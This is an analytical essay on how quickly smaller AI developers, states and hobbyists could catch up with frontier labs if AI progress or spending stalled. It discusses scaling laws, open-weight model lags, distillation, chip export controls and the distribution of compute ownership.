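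Some direct evidence also suggests that the length of tasks a model can complete rises as a power of training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that a power law fitted well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The curve flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps because the larger models had too little training data for their size, and most of the task lengths were estimated from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive. If the flattening is real, followers would do better on long tasks than the example suggests.

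### Chess

In chess, small computers have caught up with large ones at beating humans. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Twelve years later, a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, and today any cheap phone can beat the world champion.

Diminishing returns have not closed the gap between large and small developers in head-to-head competition. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. Under the Elo system, a player rated 242 points above an opponent is expected to score about 80% of the available points against them. In 2021 the best program was rated 3547, which was 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's 2882,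 the highest rating any human had reached.

By these figures, the best program should score about 98% against Carlsen at his peak, and a program with a tenth of its computing power about 92%. Give both programs 100 times more computing power and each should score over 99%. The first program should still take 80% of the points when they play each other. (Programs now earn their ratings mostly against other programs, so the comparison with Carlsen is rough.)

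The advantage that extra compute gives in a contest can also run out. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AI players of Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time, until play became perfect and more compute stopped helping. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago.

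Perfect play is a ceiling on capability, but in a complicated contest it may be very far off. Adding one row and one column to the Hex board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Hacking and military planning have no fixed board, and opponents can change their defences, so there may be no perfect play to reach.

### Which dangers would spread

Some dangerous capabilities are like beating a human at chess. Once a model can do one of these things reliably, a better model adds little to the harm. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives as examples reproducing a known software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon. If a leader's model can do one of these when a stall begins, followers' models will be able to do it after roughly the catch-up times in the previous section, starting with the developers that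 have the largest budgets.

Other uses of AI depend on outdoing an opponent. An attacker facing a defender who also uses AI needs a model that finds flaws or adapts faster than the defender's. A leading developer could keep this kind of advantage throughout a spending stall, but under a capability ceiling it would lose the part that came from having a better model.

Many harms depend partly on an attacker's absolute skill and partly on how the attacker's model compares with the defender's. Breaking into a hospital that runs old, unpatched software may take only a fixed level of skill, while breaking into a company protected by the leader's best model may take a stronger model than the leader's. The leader's advantage therefore protects only the people its systems defend. A follower's model could lose every contest with the leader's and still do great damage to everyone else, just as a chess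 program on a phone can lose to the best program and still beat every human.

Even a general lead in capability does not guarantee a good defence, because attack and defence draw on different skills. One model might be better at finding vulnerabilities and another at writing patches. In some contests, the side with even the smallest lead gets all the benefit. This happens when two attackers are looking for the same flaw and only the first to find it gains, so two models with almost identical test scores could produce very different results.

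The choice of measure also matters for safety tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *ε* of cases, and the harm from each case grows by a factor *r* every year because more capable models can do more damage. The expected harm after *t* years is *ε × r<sup>t</sup>*, which can rise even while *ε* falls. If a follower's model misbehaves almost as rarely as the leader's, their test scores will be similar, but those scores don't measure how much damage either model does when it misbehaves.

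### Reinforcement learning, secret methods and time

The original model assumes that AI models learn from a fixed body of human text and converge because there is only so much to learn from it. Developers now also train models by reward (reinforcement learning) and on data that other models generate, which can teach skills that are not in human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds for these methods. This is a serious limitation, given the gains that training by reward has already produced.

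Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how reinforcement learning improves with compute. The share of problems that a model solved followed an S-shaped curve up to a ceiling below 100%. The ceiling depended on the training method. Doing the calculations in the model's last layer with more precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Smaller developers could therefore get close to the ceiling of their own method and still trail a developer with a better one.

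This matters because the theorems assume that both developers are on the same curve. If a follower's method has a lower ceiling, more compute won't close the gap, and the follower has to find or copy the better method. Khatri and colleagues published their method, so any developer can now use it, but leading developers usually keep such details secret.

Leading developers may also not reach the ceiling soon enough for smaller ones to catch up. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that gains from reinforcement learning level off only at a late stage, well beyond what most developers can afford. Before that, performance rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so a leader with ten times the compute keeps a steady advantage.

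Secret methods could slow followers in ordinary training as well. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the MMLU-Pro scores and training compute of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, which suggests that leaders owe their position mostly to spending. Among smaller models, though, some developers needed 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance. In the worked example, a follower at that disadvantage would need about three extra years.

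Not all of that difference comes from methods a company could keep secret for long. Mertens and colleagues found that models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so even developers with the best methods do not get consistent results. The estimate for developers may also include the benefit of learning from a stronger model, which followers can also do.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* points out that secrecy cannot prevent convergence on measures with an upper limit, as long as some progress reaches everyone. But this claim is about the very long run, and a stall might last only a few years. In the example with METR's measure, the follower first succeeds on half of one-hour tasks 1.6 years after the leader does. For tasks that take a month of work, the delay is 5.1 years, because the gap in spending has had more time to grow.

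A spending stall would stop that delay from growing, but it might also slow algorithmic progress. In the model Whitfill and colleagues use, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. Suppose the leader's budget stopped growing in October 2026 and its compute then grew only as fast as chips improved. At the example's growth rates, algorithms would eventually improve 1.25-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, and the follower would be 7.3 years behind instead of 2.9. The model leaves out research by AI systems, which could shorten the delay.

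## How far behind are followers now, and what holds them back?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a composite index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The leader on that date was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

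Other groups use different tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averages the gap on Epoch AI's general capability index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data on task length. For hacking, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a separate Epoch AI index, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one Chinese model on nine benchmarks in five fields.

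| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 3 months | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General index | Amazon Ergo (US) | 6 months | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General index | Average of the best since January 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 |
| Length of tasks completed | Best open models | 4.4 months | Mozilla, September 2026 |
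| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry, October 2026 |
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 (China) | Just under 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Five fields, with some unpublished tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 8 months | CAISI, May 2026 |

### Why test scores can understate the lag

Other estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier are much shorter than CAISI's eight months. In DeepSeek's own results, the model performed on par with models about two months old. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses a public index, puts the gap at 2.2 months, the smallest it has recorded.

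The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96–97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. Both models solve nearly every problem on such tests, so the scores cannot show how far apart they are. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. On difficult hacking puzzles, they scored 32% and 71%. CAISI used a method from educational testing to combine all the results, estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. By that estimate, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the comparison, but it committed to its set of tests in advance.

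Developers can also tune their models to tests with public questions. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, using 17 benchmarks in total.

Followers trail by more on long tasks than on short ones. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The British and American institutes ran it on Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous flagship, in July 2026 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in a browser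 component into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

These comparisons are not entirely even. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less from them. AISI also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

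Finally, leaders have models that they do not sell. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix security holes. Raschka's method counts only publicly available models, so the lag behind a leader's best internal model is longer by however long the leader holds that model back. Holding a model back does not stop other developers from building models with similar skills. Writing for Anthropic about five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks without human help.

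Estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6–10 months through most of 2025 and 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The public-index tracker shows the lag falling from nearly ten months in December 2024 to 2–3.5 months in 2026, but *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025. In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones within a year. That seems unlikely, because developers of open models learn partly from closed ones.

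The best Chinese companies seem to be three to ten months behind, depending on the task. If the leaders stopped, these companies would probably need longer than that to catch up, as the follower does in Gan's model.

### How crowded the field has become

A lag describes only the best follower. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines the rest of the field using data from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The paper uses eight categories with a continuous record, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing.

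Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap to the leader shrank by 53% for the 10th-ranked model, 61% for the 20th and 66% for the 50th. A few companies releasing many similar models could produce that pattern, but the number of separate developers near the top also grew. The number within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points grew 1.4-fold. A model 100 points behind should win about 36% of its contests with the leader.

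Usage also spread across more model developers. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure gives little weight to developers with tiny shares of usage.

Raman and colleagues attribute crowding to a combination of diminishing returns and competition. In their model, each developer divides its investment among several capabilities to win as many comparisons as it can, after allowing for cost. Suppose a developer that trails in a capability makes up at least a fixed fraction of its gap each round, and the returns to further investment eventually fall to zero. The leader's gains then shrink toward zero, while the follower keeps gaining as long as any gap remains, so the gap must close.

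The assumption about followers is the harder one to satisfy, but the data give it some support. A developer that was 10 points further behind in a category tended to gain 4.8 points more there with its next release. That figure is adjusted for each developer's usual gains and for the period, so it does not measure how fast a follower would catch a leader that had stopped improving. The researchers also do not claim that competition on leaderboards caused the crowding.

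The field is probably less crowded in ability than in ratings, because someone voting on two short answers may see no difference between models that would perform very differently on a 20-hour task. Developers also keep particular strengths. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Still, the field has clearly become more crowded, even while the leaders were advancing quickly, and a stall would add to this trend.

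### The period after GPT-4

The closest precedent for a stall began in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. No rival clearly surpassed the original GPT-4 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did in March 2024. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, was the first open model to approach the frontier, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, but it did not match GPT-4. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored as high on Raschka's index as a closed model released 71 days earlier. An open-weight developer had therefore passed the original GPT-4 within 16 months of its release.

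At the end of 2024, the programmer Simon Willison counted 18 organisations with models ranked above the original GPT-4 on LM Arena, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*. The number of developers at that level had grown from one to 18 in 21 months.

The costs of GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 fit the catch-up formula well. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) cites estimates of $60 million to $100 million for training GPT-4, and a reported cost of under $6 million for R1, which came out in January 2025. At the rates in the worked example, a developer with between a tenth and a seventeenth of the leader's budget should catch up in 1.7 to 2.1 years. R1 came out 1.8 years after GPT-4. The match is partly luck, because R1 was much better than GPT-4 at reasoning, and the $6 million covers only the final training run of the model R1 was built on.

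Grogan concludes that training large models gives a company no lasting advantage. The GPT-4 period supports that conclusion for any fixed level of capability, but not for the frontier, because the leaders had moved on by the time many others matched GPT-4. OpenAI released better versions of GPT-4 and then, in September 2024, its first reasoning model. The period was not a true stall, mainly because the leaders' spending and research continued while progress in the best publicly available model paused for a year. Grogan quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that frontier models then cost about $100 million to train and that companies were already working on models that would cost about $1 billion.

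Followers also had help that they might lose in a real stall. By 2024 they could learn from closed models that were better than the one they were trying to match. Investors were putting large sums into new AI companies because they expected rapid progress, and a stall caused by poor returns would lead them to invest less. The GPT-4 period shows that many developers can catch up with a fixed target within two years, but catching up might take longer if the whole industry had stalled.

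### Secret methods

Secrecy has not protected new methods for long. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained its first reasoning model, but about four months later DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a description of its training. By Raschka's count, R1 came 130 days after the first closed model with the same score.

The study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues, which traced most of the differences among top models to compute, also measured the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guessing. This is a modest level that the best models had already passed in January 2023. By early 2025, the compute needed to reach it had fallen 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The larger drop may be largely due to small models that learned from larger ones.

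Shared and proprietary methods contributed about equally to these savings. Shared progress alone reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly threefold a year. That is close to the 2.8-fold rate in the worked example, so a follower could catch up about as fast as in that example without learning anyone's secrets. It would miss the other half of the savings unless it developed similar methods or copied them.

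A developer does not seem to need many secrets to become a strong follower. The study estimates that DeepSeek used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with about 60 times for Microsoft, the most efficient company. The share of the best model's performance that came from compute rose from 77% in the study's first period to 88% in its last. A follower that knew all of a leader's methods would still have needed most of the leader's compute to match its best model at the time.

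### Learning from a stronger model

A follower can skip much of the research a leader had to do through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers and, where they are visible, its reasoning steps. A joint investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data Chinese developers use for training.

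Nobody has measured how much of that progress comes from distillation. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, notes that Chinese companies have also invented techniques that American ones now use. The essay proposes measuring what share of each foreign release derives from American models. It speculates that if the share is large, a slowdown by American companies would slow Chinese ones too, and no treaty would be necessary.

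That argument is stronger about overtaking than about catching up. If American companies stopped advancing, a Chinese developer eight months behind could keep distilling their existing models until it had nearly caught up. It would then have no stronger model to imitate, and further progress would have to come from its own research. Distillation would therefore tend to bring followers to just behind the stopped frontier, and that would be enough to crowd the field even if none of them ever took the lead.

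Leaders can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious customers, hiding their models' reasoning or selling their best models only to people they trust. These measures reduce revenue, which would be scarce in a stall that began with disappointing returns. They also work only while every developer at the frontier applies them. Once one follower publishes weights at the leaders' level, everyone else can distil that model without needing permission.

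### Chips

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. American export controls are one reason for the difference. Chinese developers partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to close this route. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need licences for advanced AI chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times,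 2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind.

The effect of such a rule depends on whether the frontier is moving. If Moonshot's releases came half as often and each brought the same improvement as before, it would fall another six months behind a moving frontier every year. If the frontier had stopped, Moonshot would still reach it, but would take twice as long. A developer with too few chips can also train for longer, or wait until better algorithms reduce the number of operations it needs. Export controls can therefore hold a follower back indefinitely during a race, but during a long stall they mostly delay it, and the delay is longest if algorithms stop improving too.

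### Researchers and published work

A shortage of skilled researchers is probably not holding China back. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the frontier of Chinese models and of open-weight models. Most other countries have far fewer people who have trained a large model. Woodward and Rogoyski list long-term talent development among the things smaller states would need.

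A stall could spread expertise in ways that a boom does not. Leaders that cut their budgets might lay off researchers, who could take what they know to followers. Ambitious researchers would also have less reason to stay with a leader whose models had stopped improving. But if governments came to treat AI expertise as a military secret, they might restrict where those researchers could work.

Followers also depend on what others publish, and open-weight developers already withhold a lot of information. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Other developers can run and modify these models but cannot reproduce them from scratch.

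Open-weight developers might also stop publishing weights. The House Homeland Security Committee regards China's open releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and says the developers have begun to turn that position into revenue. If the strongest open developers closed their next models, everyone who relied on them would be stuck at the level of the last release, but would not fall below it, because nobody can recall published weights. Closing later models would not stop frontier capability from spreading if the developers had already published models that matched the stalled frontier.

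### What smaller firms, states and hobbyists could build

If the frontier stopped advancing, well-funded smaller companies would be the most likely to reach it. Moonshot, Zhipu (the maker of the GLM models) and DeepSeek are already within a year of the current frontier on the measures above. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models but many more developers of open ones. A company that could spend $50 million on a training run, about a tenth of a leader's budget, would probably catch up during a five-year stall if it could get the chips.

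A company with much less money would do better to train an existing open-weight model further for a particular purpose. It could then offer a capable product almost at once, but it would not become an independent developer, because the quality of its model would depend on what others had chosen to publish.

States' prospects vary widely. The United States and China have leading companies and control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that other countries can realistically control their data, their rules and how they run and deploy AI models, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They recommend that these countries negotiate guaranteed access, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool resources with neighbours. Their concern about access dates from June 2026, when the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences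 before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The argument against national programmes rests on the pace of progress, so a stall would weaken it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the cost of a leading model multiplies by two to three and a half each year. A government that starts late is therefore likely to fall further behind. If the frontier stopped advancing, the target would stay fixed and get cheaper to reach every year, and dozens of states can afford a $50 million training run. Chips and experienced staff would then be the main obstacles. Mozilla describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code. The model does not compete with the best, but it shows that a small country can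 assemble the people and equipment for a serious attempt. A group of states that pooled their chips during a five-year stall might well match the frontier.

Hobbyists could not train such a model in any plausible stall. A budget of $5,000 is a hundred-thousandth of the cost of a frontier run, so the formula gives a catch-up time of 8.4 years at past rates and almost 24 if algorithms improved only 9% a year. But hobbyists can run models that others have trained. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. The largest open models are too large to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, and a top consumer card holds about 32.

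Renting computing power removes much of that limit. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against $85 with the closed models it compared them to. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but users had not yet received. The model used them to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

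## What advantage would the owners of the most computing power keep?

Every running copy of a model occupies chips, so a follower with far fewer chips than the leaders could do far less with an equally good model. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A follower that could afford one $50 million training run a year would spend a thousandth of that. In the worked example, it would still reach a stopped frontier in 1.7 years, because the leader's last training run cost only ten times as much as the follower's. But it would have only a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity to run the resulting model.

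### What extra computing power buys

An owner with 1,000 times as much inference compute can run about 1,000 times as many copies of a model, or let each copy work longer on a problem. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate about 500 million tokens a second if they all ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. That figure is for the longest requests in the estimate, which resemble the work of AI agents, and it is enough for 14 million copies writing 35 tokens a second each. On the same basis, all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run roughly three million copies, and a follower with a thousandth as many chips about 3,000. Closed models may be larger or smaller than Kimi K2.6, which would change both numbers but not the ratio.

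Running more copies of a model helps most when the work divides easily. Thousands of copies can each search a different program for security flaws, but they can't all work at once on a proof in which every step depends on the last. Letting one copy reason for longer may help more with a problem like that. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that using ten times more inference compute on a task improves performance by the same amount as using 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. A thousand times more inference compute would match 27 to 1,000 times more pre-training compute if the gains continued that far. The gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and raising that plateau takes research.

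Ord considers a future in which trained models improve slowly and most new capability comes from running them for longer. This resembles a capability ceiling on training but not yet on inference. Normally a developer that has finished training a model can use the same chips to run it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated that they could run millions of copies. If each copy needed 100 times more compute to perform well, the chips could handle only 1% as many tasks. The best performance would go to whoever could pay for it. By 2025 OpenAI was already charging ten times more for access to the versions of its models that used the most inference compute.

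Copying a model would also be worth less, because someone who stole or downloaded the weights would still have to pay to run them, and at large scale that would be the main expense. Open-weight models would therefore spread less power than their test scores suggest.

The important exception is an actor that needs excellent results on only a few tasks, such as finding out how to obtain a biological weapon. It can concentrate all its compute on them. In Ord's illustration, a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give smaller, real examples. A model with only 4 billion parameters performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini after researchers found a better way to combine many attempts at an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger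 Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Even a small budget could pay for many hacking attempts. The British institute estimated that one long simulated network attack with an open-weight model cost $46, so $1 million would pay for more than 21,000 attempts. A follower with that budget could not come close to a leader's total output, but it could put a great deal of effort into one target.

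### Will falling prices remove the advantage?

Ord's conclusions depend on running costs staying high. Epoch AI has replied that these costs can be a burden in the short run but probably won't last, because the price of reaching any given capability falls quickly. In an earlier analysis of six benchmarks, it found this price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions got 40 times cheaper each year. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, so they may not continue.

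*Meek Models* uses the slowest of these rates, 9-fold a year, to model a user who always pays the same amount per token. The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size, so after a year this user can run a model nine times larger. In the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model nine times larger corresponds to about 81 times more training compute. Better training methods add another factor of 2.8. The effective training compute of the user's model therefore grows about 227-fold a year, while that of the leader's model grows 14-fold. The calculation counts some improvements twice, but the gap closes quickly even if the true figure is much lower. Once the user catches up, their progress slows to the leader's pace, because nobody can run a better model than the best one available.

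If the frontier stops advancing, how long a user must wait to afford the best model depends on how many times more it costs per token than they can pay. The table gives the wait in years for three rates of cost decline. The 3-fold rate is the slower estimate from earlier, which excludes savings from cheaper hardware.

| Yearly fall in price | Best model costs 10 times too much | 100 times | 1,000 times |
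|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 9-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 40-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

These figures measure the quality of a single answer, and they assume that someone sells access to the best model or publishes its weights. If running a model gets nine times cheaper each year, the leader and the follower can both run nine times as many copies each year, so the leader can still run 1,000 times as many as the follower. After 3.1 years, the follower could run as many copies as the leader could at the start. That would be enough for a task that needs a fixed number of copies, but not for a race to find a software flaw, because the leader could still search 1,000 times as much code.

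PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that cheap and mid-range models kept getting cheaper, while the price of the most capable ones held steady or fell more slowly. Anthropic cancelled a plan to raise the price of its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 to $3 per million input tokens. But renting chips had become about 30% more expensive by May 2026.

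The likely reason is that demand is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about 10-fold. The demand figure is rough because it comes mostly from token counts from Google and other providers. If both trends continued, access to the best models would get more expensive and everyday users would move to smaller ones. A stall might slow demand, because no new abilities would attract new customers. But demand could also keep growing for years as businesses found uses for existing models, and the owners of scarce chips could then charge high prices or keep the capacity for themselves.

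### Who has the chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with as much computing power as about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a data-centre chip that researchers use as a unit. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of that power, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total. Chinese companies had just over 5%, not counting chips they smuggled in or rented abroad, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The 10% share for China in the previous section comes from customs and production records of where chips ended up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that one large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre.

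The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Share of all AI compute sold |
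|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 5% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 3% |

Together these developers used less than a third of all the computing power sold, and probably less than half of what was in operation. Other companies used the rest, for example to recommend videos, generate images or run open-weight models. A follower with money can therefore rent capacity if the owners are willing to serve it.

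If spending on computing power stopped growing in 2031 instead of 2026, the leading developers might hold a much larger share of the world's chips when it did. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6-fold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's. In 2025 OpenAI's quadrupled while the world's tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total and both kept quadrupling each year while the world's total kept tripling, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. This calculation is only an illustration.

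The world's total computing power would keep growing during a spending stall, because companies would still buy chips each year and the chips would still improve. If the world kept spending what it spent in 2025, and each dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, the stock would be about 11 times larger after five years, ignoring chips that wore out.

### What a financial crash would do

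A crash in AI investment could spread these chips among many users or concentrate them further. What follows is mostly conjecture, because there is no close precedent.

Borrowing is the main reason to expect owners to sell. The five largest owners were on track to spend more on new equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their businesses brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Some data centres also serve as collateral for loans, and outside investors own part of others, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If the borrowers failed, lenders would take over chips they had no use for and rent them out for whatever they could get. Small firms, universities and governments could benefit without needing a whole data centre, because running models, unlike training them, works well on chips spread over many sites.

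Other facts suggest that a few companies would end up with more of the computing power. Few buyers have the electricity, cooling and staff to run hundreds of thousands of chips, and the five largest owners have other businesses to support them. The most relevant case so far is SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. SpaceXAI rented all of it to Anthropic in 2026, and Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for it and part of Colossus 2. The deal was made during a boom, when chips were scarce, so it is weak evidence about what would happen in a crash.

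The cause of the crash would affect how many chips fell idle. If customers had lost interest in AI, many chips would sit unused. If they still wanted existing models but investors no longer expected better ones, most chips would stay busy.

Cheaper chips would not by themselves help followers catch up in capacity. If rents fell by 80%, everyone could rent five times as much with the same money, and a follower with a thousandth of the leader's budget would still have a thousandth of its chips. Followers would gain ground only if their budgets held up better than the leaders'. State programmes' budgets might well do so, because they depend on taxes instead of investors. OpenAI and Anthropic could lose ground to the companies that rent them chips, because if they couldn't pay, they would lose the capacity and the owners would keep the chips.

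The most likely outcome may be that many more people can rent chips cheaply while fewer companies own them. The low prices might not outlast the stall, because once a better method appeared, owners would want to use their chips themselves or rent them to the highest bidder.

### How much a lead would be worth when progress resumed

A stall might last long enough for many followers to catch up. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the wait for a new method using the rule of thumb that the next advance will probably take about as long as the time since the last one. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally important is nine more years, with a 25% chance of less than three. In the worked example, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget needs 3.4 years to catch up, and the same rule gives a 73% chance that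 the wait will be longer than that. Alexander thinks progress will be faster than the rule implies, because there are now many more researchers and AI can help them. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while leading companies tried ideas they already had.

Whoever found the new method would have a lead, and how much that lead mattered would depend on how fast AI was then improving. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2<sup>*L/d*</sup> times as capable as its nearest rival. A four-month lead makes the leader 1.26 times as capable if capability doubles every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month.

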